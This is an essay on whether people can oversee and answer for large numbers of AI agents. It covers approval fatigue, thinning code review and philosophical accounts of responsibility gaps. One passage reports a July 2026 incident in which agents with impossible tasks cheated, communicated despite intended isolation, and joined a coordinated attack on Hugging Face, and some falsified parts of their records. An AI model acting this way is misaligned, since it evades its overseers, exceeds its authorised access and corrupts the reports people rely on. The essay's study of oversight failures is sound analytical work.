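METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments in July 2026. Most people run far fewer agents, but for long hours. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming agent, run it for an average of 20 hours a week. Its own engineers have handed most of their programming to Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

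By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 per cent of these requests.

That number alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. If 97 per cent of them were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they can still say no. The comparison is suggestive, but people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they think it is dangerous.

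Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, but did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse about 3 per cent of all requests, so the 5 per cent figure is not far above what people would achieve by refusing requests at random at that rate.

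The exact numbers call for caution. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so developers protecting a real project might be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these approvals with an automated check. Even so, the drop over a session is expected from Mackworth's work, and the low overall figure fits the research on rare faults.

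The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Human reviewers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. In that experiment, human review contributed almost nothing to safety, although a log would have recorded a human decision for every command.

By June 2026, many users of Claude Code's command-line version had stopped deciding whether to approve each command. Almost half of active users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

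People seem to let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code proceed without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to a summary of that study on the AI wiki jc-aiwiki, the share rises above 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

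Experienced users may have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), which could be better supervision. They may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. The interruption rate can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't include the times a user should have stepped in and didn't.

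In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice fits its findings if such changes are infrequent, because a person who gets three requests a day can treat each one more like a plan than the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

### A correct answer from the wrong method

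A reviewer only has to read a clearly dangerous command to know to refuse it, but much of what agents do is harder to judge. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks properly.

In one task, an agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a light on and off. The accepted method was to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they checked its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. They called the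 result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the numbers might have been wrong too.

An even smaller error was possible when agents labelled the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. One of the programming languages involved numbers its first item zero and another numbers it one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one frame of video, yet the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher guarded against such errors by looking for a few specific signs, such as whether the traces for the left and right legs alternated as they do when a fly walks, but even that check might not reveal a shift of one frame.

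Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components. The supervisor needs *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means seeing and interpreting both the output and the steps and assumptions behind it. *Control* is the ability to direct the agent, for example by limiting the data and tools it can use. *Intervention* is stepping in soon enough to fix a problem, and it depends on the other three.

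They argue that companies tend to provide for intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its faults are rare and people become complacent.

Volume damages observation more than the other components. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them. Checking 1,000 such answers would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Checking only the final answers would take a small fraction of that time, but that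 check would have passed the agent with the single fly.

The laboratory's examples show that a specialist can examine an output, find it acceptable and still not know what the agent did. The scientists found out because their job was to investigate the agents' steps, but a busy supervisor in the same position would have approved the file. The laboratory was testing agents rather than relying on them for live research, and its examples can't show how often agents reach good answers by bad methods.

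### Twice as many changes to review

A much larger study, using different methods, found that one organisation's output rose sharply without visible damage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before the company adopts, or "merges", them.

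The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers active for at least three months, the average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also declined a little.

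A manager who saw only those numbers might conclude that the reviewers had coped. The review records suggest otherwise.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Together with the percentages in the table, these figures suggest that the number of changes no human reviewed increased about ninefold.

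The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Because there were more reviewers, the total number of reviews with comments rose. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, much as checking time limits fan-out, and the company routed the extra work around them.

An approval without a comment can still follow a careful reading. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to a decision. Reviewers therefore gave some AI-written work more attention, while a growing share of it received none.

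### What flat revert rates can show

A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than write another fix. Flat revert rates are therefore good evidence that the company did not begin merging large numbers of changes that immediately broke its product, because engineers would have had to revert them.

The revert rate is much less sensitive to damage that appears slowly. Suppose two in every 100 changes contain a serious fault and careful review catches half of these, so one faulty change gets through. If reviewers stopped paying any attention, two would get through. If a quarter of the faults that got through were found quickly and reverted, the loss of human review would add one revert for every 400 changes. A company could easily overlook this increase, because engineers also revert changes for many other reasons.

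Some faults never lead to a revert. A security weakness may go unnoticed for years, and working code that nobody understands will cause trouble only when someone has to change it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and ease of maintenance. They looked for bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found no excess, but they could link a fix to a change only by its author and program. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out other harms.

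The merge rate is weaker evidence because it records the reviewers' own decisions, so a team that approved everything without reading it would have a very high merge rate.

Even a perfect measure of quality would not show how the company had maintained it. The agents may have made fewer mistakes, or the automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. In either case, the software could be as good as before even though the person who approved it knew less about it. Quality matters most to customers, but what the approver no longer knows also matters to the argument about responsibility, unless someone else in the company knows it.

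The company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending, so it may not be typical. Studies of public software projects have had mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects also merged agents' work faster. It attributes the extra comments to reviewers engaging more with agents' contributions and to complex tasks needing more discussion.

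Whether a code change gets reviewed may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and counted how many pull requests had a formal review by someone other than their author. The rate for changes without signs of AI stayed at about 80 per cent. The rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for the contributors. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. Automation seems to have widened an existing gap, since only about half of this group's changes had received a review in early 2024, before signs of AI appeared in the data.

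### What agents do together

All these reviews examine one action or one agent's work at a time. Suppose a company has 40 purchasing agents, each allowed to spend up to £1,000 without asking. A warehouse runs short of a part, and each of the 40 agents notices and orders £900 worth. Anyone who checked the orders individually would find a real shortage, a fair price and a sum within the limit. The company has spent £36,000 when it needed only £900 worth of the part, but that mistake is visible only in the total.

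*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats such failures as a separate category because they arise from the interaction between agents. It distinguishes systems by who governs them. A company that runs every agent can at least inspect and change the whole system. When several organisations put agents into a shared marketplace, each controls only its own. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. The purchasing company could fix its problem with one rule about total spending. If the 40 agents belonged to 40 companies buying from the same supplier, no company could impose that rule on all of them.

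In the largest documented case, one company ran all the agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat, and found a way to communicate. METR found that over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To keep up with the messages and files, a person would have had to read one about every six seconds, day and night.

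The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their tasks to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and together they reached results that none could have reached alone. A supervisor who looked only at an agent's score would have seen a failed attempt and missed its contribution to the group project. Graicunas's formula gives more than 1.4 million relationships among 1,200 subordinates, and some of those relationships mattered a great deal here.

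A supervisor who carefully read a single transcript from the incident could have found something badly wrong, because the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But the supervisor would have missed the size of the operation and how the agents had organised it, and might reasonably have stopped one agent and left hundreds running.

People also could not have reconstructed the events afterwards by reading the transcripts unaided. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long. To read them all, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the record on a small scale.

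Checking a whole group can require much less human attention than checking each member. Since OpenAI's agents were not supposed to communicate, an alarm triggered by the first message between them would have alerted a supervisor without anyone judging the other 70,000. Someone at the purchasing company needs to check one total instead of 40 orders. But someone has to think of the right alarm or total beforehand, and the agents in July communicated by a route OpenAI had not intended them to use.

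## What a person needs in order to be responsible

Suppose a hospital administrator runs 1,000 AI agents that rearrange appointments, and one night an agent cancels a patient's cancer scan to make room for a routine one. The administrator is asleep, but she would probably have missed the cancellation even if she had been awake and at her desk, because the agents make thousands of changes a day. Whether she is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

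### Blame, explanation, prevention and payment

The patient might *blame* the administrator, which means thinking she deserves resentment or punishment for the delay. He might also demand an *explanation* of why it happened and why agents had the power to cancel scans at all. Philosophers call the duty to give such an explanation "answerability". Even before anything went wrong, the administrator's job gave her a duty to *prevent* this sort of harm. Somebody may also have to *pay* compensation.

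People often have one of these responsibilities without the others. Parents may pay for a window their child broke although they did nothing wrong. A government minister has to explain mistakes made by officials she has never met. A lifeguard has a duty to prevent drownings even on days when nobody goes near the water.

Limited attention has no direct effect on the duty to pay, because under strict liability the law can make the hospital pay regardless of what anyone knew. Limited attention changes the duty to prevent harm but doesn't remove it. The administrator can't have a duty to read every change, since nobody could do that, but she can have a duty to stop agents from cancelling cancer scans without asking a person.

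Her ability to explain suffers more. She can say why she let agents change bookings and how she tested them, but not why an agent cancelled a particular scan, unless it left a record she can follow.

The five-step argument is strongest when "responsible" means "to blame for this particular act", because it seems unfair to blame someone for an act that she didn't know about and couldn't have stopped at the time. But the argument gives her no reason to refuse the patient an explanation or to leave the agents as they are.

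### Knowing and acting beforehand

Premise 1 makes responsibility depend on some knowledge of an act and some influence over it. Ordinary cases support only a weak version of this. A driver who pulls out without looking doesn't know a cyclist is there, but people blame him because he would have known if he had looked. A man who leaves a bath running and goes out can't turn off the tap when the water comes through his neighbour's ceiling, but he could have turned it off before he left.

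So a person can be responsible for something because she should have known about it and could have acted earlier. The administrator may meet both conditions without seeing the booking. If a colleague had warned her that the agents sometimes moved urgent scans, and she did nothing, being asleep is no better an excuse than being out. The argument about span of control needs a stricter version of premise 1, in which a person must know about the act and be able to affect it as it happens. The bath is a counterexample to that version.

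Cases are harder when nobody could have known beforehand either. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether machines that learn create many such cases.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes a harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004) by looking at how people already divide responsibility for machines. A user learns what a machine will do from a manual or common knowledge, and this gives her control over it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that burns normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This division doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after its sale, because nobody can write down in advance what it will do.

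One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since it went into service. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if everyone has done their job properly. Matthias thought that society couldn't realistically give up machines like this and would have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws. Nearly 20 years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

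Matthias's argument applies even to a single lift, because the problem comes from the lift's ability to learn. Ten million drones that never changed after testing would raise the problem less than one drone that rewrote its own program in the field. But he also describes two obstacles to supervision that large numbers make worse. First, a person can't control a system in real time if it works too fast or has too many variables, as in his example of a controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Second, supervision can be possible but defeat the machine's purpose. A machine that diagnoses lung cancer in villages without a specialist would be useless if a specialist had to check it.

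Matthias thinks statistics could not fill the gap. Someone might know that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, but this is no guarantee against errors, so he says the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible.

The more agents a person has, the easier it seems to be to foresee the total harm, even though she knows less about each act. Suppose each agent makes a serious mistake on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Someone with one agent will see a mistake about once every three years and may be surprised by it. Someone with 10,000 agents should expect about ten mistakes a day, and the chance of a day without any is less than one in 20,000. She can't say which agents will go wrong, but she can be nearly certain that some will, so if she carries on without taking precautions, she can hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

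This reasoning fails if the agents' mistakes are not independent. Agents that run on the same AI model may share a fault, so thousands of them could fail in the same way on the same day after months of good results.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system does this for a reason, not because of a malfunction. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when an AI system does it.

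He thinks it would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares them to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He also thinks it makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because punishment requires someone who can suffer.

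That leaves the commander. Sparrow grants that an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. He thinks the same holds for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. But he argues that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does, and blaming the commander becomes unfair. He thinks fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

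Sparrow supports this with a comparison to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to be responsible themselves. When the children kill civilians, he says, nobody is responsible. This is hard to accept. Most people would blame the adult who gave a ten-year-old a rifle and sent him into a village, because the adult knew he couldn't control what the child did next.

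Sparrow's reason for wanting someone to be responsible also goes beyond blame. He says the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and what their reasons were. A commander could explain much of this to them, including why he sent the weapon and what he knew about it, even if he didn't deserve punishment for the particular attack.

### Denials of the gap

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and thinks superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Someone with an aggressive dog in a playground can't control which child it bites if he lets it loose, but he can control whether any child gets bitten by keeping it on its lead. Similarly, a commander may not control which target a weapon picks but can still control whether it is launched.

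This answers the demand for influence well, but it doesn't address the demand for knowledge. If the dog had been gentle for ten years and had shown no sign of changing, its owner would still have controlled whether it was on a lead, but few people would blame him for the bite.

Daniel Tigard, by contrast, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, so it isn't simply present or missing. People hold one another responsible by judging character, asking for reasons or imposing sanctions, among other ways, and they adapt these practices to new situations. If one practice doesn't fit a harm done by a machine, others will. Tigard even thinks that some could extend to the machines. Believers in the gap can reply that blame is what matters and that other forms of responsibility don't make up for its loss. But they then concede most of Tigard's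 point, since they are defending a gap in only one form of responsibility.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges people who worry about these gaps to say exactly when one occurs, given that people clearly don't escape responsibility every time they use an autonomous system, and why a gap would be so bad. He tries to rebut both the fear of harmful consequences and Sparrow's appeal to just war. One can see why by comparing a weapon that kills ten civilians a year, always with an officer to blame, with one that kills one civilian a year with nobody to blame. It would be strange to tell the people living nearby that respect for them required the first. Königs's demand to know when gaps occur also applies to the argument about span of control, because its supporters rarely say at what number of agents responsibility disappears.

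Other philosophers accept that someone must be responsible and try to say who. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, distributes responsibility across the whole military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This could work for the duties to explain and to pay, just as a guarantor can take on someone else's debt. It works less well for blame, because offering to go to prison in his brother's place doesn't make a man guilty. Signing might still help, because someone who knows she will have to answer for the machines has a reason to test them properly.

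### Meaningful human control

While philosophers debated whom to blame for harm, campaigners tried to define the control people should have beforehand. Article 36, a British group that works on the harm weapons do, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group wanted such control "over individual attacks".

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, explained meaningful human control to diplomats meeting in Geneva. Their first premise was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. Their second was that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts her to, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the machine. The second premise also applies to a tired user who approves an AI agent's fiftieth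 request of the afternoon without understanding it.

Roff and Moyes listed what gives people more control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the result she wants, how the technology works and where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

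"In time" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology. When a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, Roff and Moyes allow another system to do so. They also note that different people may do different parts of the work, such as maintaining the weapon and learning about the place where it will operate. So one supervisor doesn't have to watch everything.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drew on work about free will to turn the slogan "meaningful human control" into a philosophical theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

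*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains that these reasons include long-term plans and values as well as immediate aims. A self-driving car might brake for every pedestrian and still fail to respond to its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

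*Tracing* means that people can follow an outcome back to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". This person, who need not be the operator, must understand what the system can do and accept that she is morally responsible for it.

### Ten drones and ten thousand

Suppose drones are searching a valley for military vehicles, with permission to attack them, when their operator learns that villagers have taken shelter in a barn. She now has a reason to keep the drones away from it. The drones pass the test for tracking if they stay away as a result.

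An operator with ten drones might redirect each one by hand. She can't do that with 10,000, but she can mark the barn as off limits on a map that every drone checks before it attacks. If all the drones receive the change and obey it, the large group passes the test. A group of ten would fail it if the drones couldn't tell a tractor from a missile launcher, however closely she watched them, because they would act the same way whether or not a farmer was harmless.

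Tracing requires somebody who understands how the drones behave and accepts responsibility for them. She should know, for example, how often they mistake tractors for launchers and what they do when they lose radio contact. If the drones are identical and work separately, these facts are the same for 10,000 drones as for ten, so they take no longer to learn.

Neither condition specifies a number of drones, but both can be harder to meet with more of them. If one drone in 200 is out of contact at any moment, a group of ten will usually have none out of contact when the barn is added to the map, while a group of 10,000 will have about 50 still using the old map. If the drones coordinate with each other, thousands of them may also do things that ten never did, so the operator may not learn enough about a large group by testing a small one.

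A person with only one machine can also lack control. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) uses Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who bombs a military compound through cloud. Planners have already chosen the target, estimated the civilian casualties and programmed the coordinates. The pilot flies to the area, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself. The pilot never sees the target and can't check the estimate. Umbrello concludes that people should look for meaningful control in the whole military organisation rather than in the pilot.

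That seems right about control, but it only partly answers the question of responsibility. An organisation can have excellent control over its bombing even when each member sees only one part of it. Tracing helps because it requires an individual who understands the system.

Tracking has the opposite weakness. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has pointed out that some moral reasons apply to everybody. A drone that spared civilians would be responding to a reason that every commander has, so its behaviour wouldn't show who was responsible for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* answers that the relevant reasons belong to particular roles. A doctor owes a patient confidentiality because she is that patient's doctor, so a system that responds to this duty is responding to her reasons. The answer works only if it is clear who has which role.

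### Conditions for the person on duty

In Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's theory, the responsible person can be a designer who stopped working on the system years ago. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the person who is supposed to oversee the system now. It argues that she needs four things: enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit her role.

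The first two are close to the influence and knowledge in premise 1 and overlap with Passi and Singh's four components of oversight. Self-control and intentions are additions. Someone at the end of a long shift may have all the information on her screen and a working stop button but be too tired to use either properly. An operator whose pay depends on how many requests she clears may stop wanting to find mistakes.

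None of the four conditions specifies a number of machines. Adding agents mainly threatens the operator's access to the facts, and later their self-control as the work tires them.

Sterz and colleagues also claim that an overseer is effective if, and only if, she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that an overseer who has fitting intentions but is not effective is not morally responsible. An honest, hard-working person who can't keep up with 1,000 agents would then not be to blame for what the agents do. If this is correct, the argument about span of control succeeds for many people who supervise agents today, at least while they are on duty. They, or whoever gave them the job, could still be to blame for starting the agents.

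### Choosing to run too many agents

A drunk driver who can't brake in time to avoid a child is still responsible, because he chose to drive knowing he was unfit to. The main reply to the argument about span of control treats the overstretched supervisor in the same way. If she knowingly starts more agents than she can supervise, she is responsible for that choice, and her later inability to keep up is part of what she did wrong. Sparrow's artillery officer is similar, since he accepts the risk when he decides to fire.

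The reply is strong because it is consistent with all of the argument's claims about attention. A person who ignores the limit is at fault because the limit is real. But the comparison holds only under certain conditions.

The reply works only if she needed to supervise the agents. Driving drunk is wrong because there is no safe way to do it, but running 10,000 agents might be safe if they can only sort photographs, or if other safeguards catch the serious mistakes. The reply therefore depends on a standard for how much supervision a task requires, which it doesn't provide.

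She must also have known that she had too many agents to supervise, or have been able to find out. Drivers have a legal alcohol limit and a breath test, but there is no agreed limit on how many agents one person can supervise. A colleague could still test her by planting mistakes for her to catch, and published results also give some warning. A manager who has read about Anthropic's experiment and still relies on approvals alone can't easily claim that she expected them to work.

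Finally, the overload must have made a difference to the outcome. If a child runs out so suddenly that a sober driver would have hit her too, a drunk driver is to blame for driving drunk, but it's less clear that he is to blame for her death. With AI agents, it may be impossible to know whether the overload made a difference. Suppose a supervisor with a reasonable number of agents would catch half of their harmful mistakes, and an overstretched one catches 5 per cent. Of every 100 such mistakes, 95 now get through instead of 50. The overload accounts for 45 of the 95, but nobody can tell which ones. A patient who asks whether proper supervision would have saved his scan can learn only that the chance was a little under half.

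The reply therefore better supports holding the overstretched supervisor responsible for the total harm her agents caused than for each separate act. It may not show that she is to blame for every act.

### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

A drunk driver knows what sort of accident he might cause, but AI agents sometimes do harm that nobody expected. It is less clear that choosing to deploy them makes a person responsible for that kind of harm.

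How foreseeable a harm is depends on how specifically it is described. OpenAI probably didn't foresee the route by which its agents communicated in July 2026, but it could have foreseen that agents with impossible tasks might cheat or get round the barriers between them. People could hardly ever be blamed for an accident if they had to foresee its details, and they could be blamed for every accident if they only had to foresee that "something might go wrong". The sensible level of detail is somewhere in between, and is probably the level at which a person could have taken a useful precaution.

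*Anticipatory Human Oversight* builds its theory on this idea. It describes the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings. Each refusal makes sense by itself, so she would not have objected to any one of them, but most fall on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. According to the paper, her task is to set out beforehand what the agent should give weight to and when it must ask her, then to inspect the pattern of its behaviour and revise her instructions.

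If she does this carelessly, she may be to blame for the result. If she does it well and harm happens anyway, the paper says she still owes the people affected an answer. It calls this strict moral answerability because the obligation doesn't depend on fault.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can be answerable only if she had a chance to respond to the reasons against what she did, and she has no such chance when the harm is unforeseeable. The paper borrows a reply from Maximilian Kiener, one of its authors. The person may have had no chance to stop this particular leak of a confidential draft, but she did have a chance to take precautions against leaks, and taking them is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking drafts.

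A person can have a meaningful duty to answer for something that wasn't her fault, though a defender of the five-step argument could call this responsibility "in name only". The duty would be empty if all she could do was read out a log, but she can also say what she was trying to protect, admit that her instructions missed something, apologise and change them. She may also be able to show that she did nothing wrong. All of this takes real knowledge of how she set up the agent, but not of every message it sent.

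The paper's method also requires records that the person in charge can read, and a million machine-readable justifications would not count. The paper says people should not use a high-risk system until somebody can oversee it properly. According to the paper, the record of existing agents suggests that they don't yet meet its standards.

The paper's analysis of responsibility covers only cases where one person, the principal, is in charge of the agents. That excludes most companies and every army, as well as cases where agents negotiate with one another. The theory fits the head of a research group much better than it fits the commander of Amodei's 10 million drones.

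### When an employer sets the ratio

Unlike the drunk driver, who chose to drive, many people who supervise agents don't choose how many they get. If the hospital gives its administrator 1,000 agents because it has cut the other four administrators, somebody else made the decision that overstretched her.

She still has some responsibility. She can tell her manager that she is losing track, and if she sees agents cancelling urgent scans, she should stop them even if she misses her targets as a result. How much more anyone can fairly expect of her depends on what would happen to her if she refused the work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* acknowledges that employers' rules shape the instructions a principal can give, so the principal is partly passing on constraints she didn't write.

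In practice, the person who gets blamed may not be the one who made the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a nearby person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

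In a moral crumple zone, someone is blamed for an accident without deserving it. The same accident can also produce a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, because an organisation that can't find anyone at fault may blame whoever is convenient. Sparrow saw this danger for commanders, who might be punished for a machine's decisions.

Approval prompts make it easier to hold an operator responsible, because they leave a record with the operator's name on it. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes how testing can weaken the judgement behind such a record. She imagines a system that identifies military targets correctly, but whose testers distrust it whenever a target stands beside something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the testers start to agree with the system. This reduces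 mistakes, but it also removes one of the things that led people to disagree with the system. If the system later gets a target wrong, the operator who approves it may not know that anything is missing from the screen, but the approval will still be logged under the operator's name.

Someone could misuse the reply about drunk driving in the same way, by telling an operator that she accepted the risk when she took the job. To apply it fairly, an investigator would have to find out who set the number of agents, who could have reduced it, and who knew how many mistakes the operators were missing. The manager who assigned the administrator 1,000 agents may never have looked at any of them. If the manager chose that number after seeing the error rates, she had both knowledge and influence when they mattered, and she deserves more of the blame than the person on duty that night.

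## Why commanders can answer for large human armies

A general with a million soldiers can't watch them all, and he learns about most of what they do late or never. People still blame him if he lets them murder prisoners, so having many subordinates doesn't by itself remove his responsibility. Anyone who thinks that one person can't be responsible for 10 million drones has to explain what an army has that the drones lack.

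### Ten layers of supervisors

A general commands an army through layers of officers. If everyone who supervises others has exactly five subordinates, the number Urwick was most comfortable with, the general has five people one step below him, 25 two steps below and 5^10, or 9,765,625, soldiers ten steps below. That is close to the size of Amodei's drone army.

*Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin) estimates the number of managers in a hierarchy as (*n* − 1) ÷ (*r* − 1), where *n* is the number of workers and *r* is the span of control. An army of 9,765,625 soldiers with a span of five therefore needs 9,765,624 ÷ 4 = 2,441,406 supervisors, in ten layers with the general at the top. About 1.95 million of these supervisors are in the lowest layer and lead soldiers directly. The paper says that spans in most real organisations range from four to ten. With a span of ten, an army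 of 10 million would need about 1.1 million supervisors in seven layers.

The hierarchy adds supervisors until nobody has more subordinates than they can oversee, without raising anyone's limit. With a span of five, this takes one supervisor for every four soldiers, counting supervisors at every level.

The general knows no more about a particular private than the drone commander knows about a particular drone, but he does know his five immediate subordinates. He can judge whether they are honest, ask how they check on their own subordinates, and replace them. If a private shoots a prisoner, his sergeant may be to blame for ignoring signs that the private was dangerous, and the general may be to blame for letting his officers think he didn't care about prisoners. These are separate failures, so blaming the sergeant doesn't excuse the general.

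Companies work on the same principle. Spinellis's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* states that managers delegate execution but not accountability. But layers of managers help only if those managers supervise the people below them. In one of the paper's examples, the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a 230-year-old bank, in 1995 by hiding the losses from unauthorised trades. He effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed it, and the reporting lines were so ambiguous that nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. The inquiry found that management had failed to understand what it had delegated or to act on warnings.

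### What gets lost between the layers

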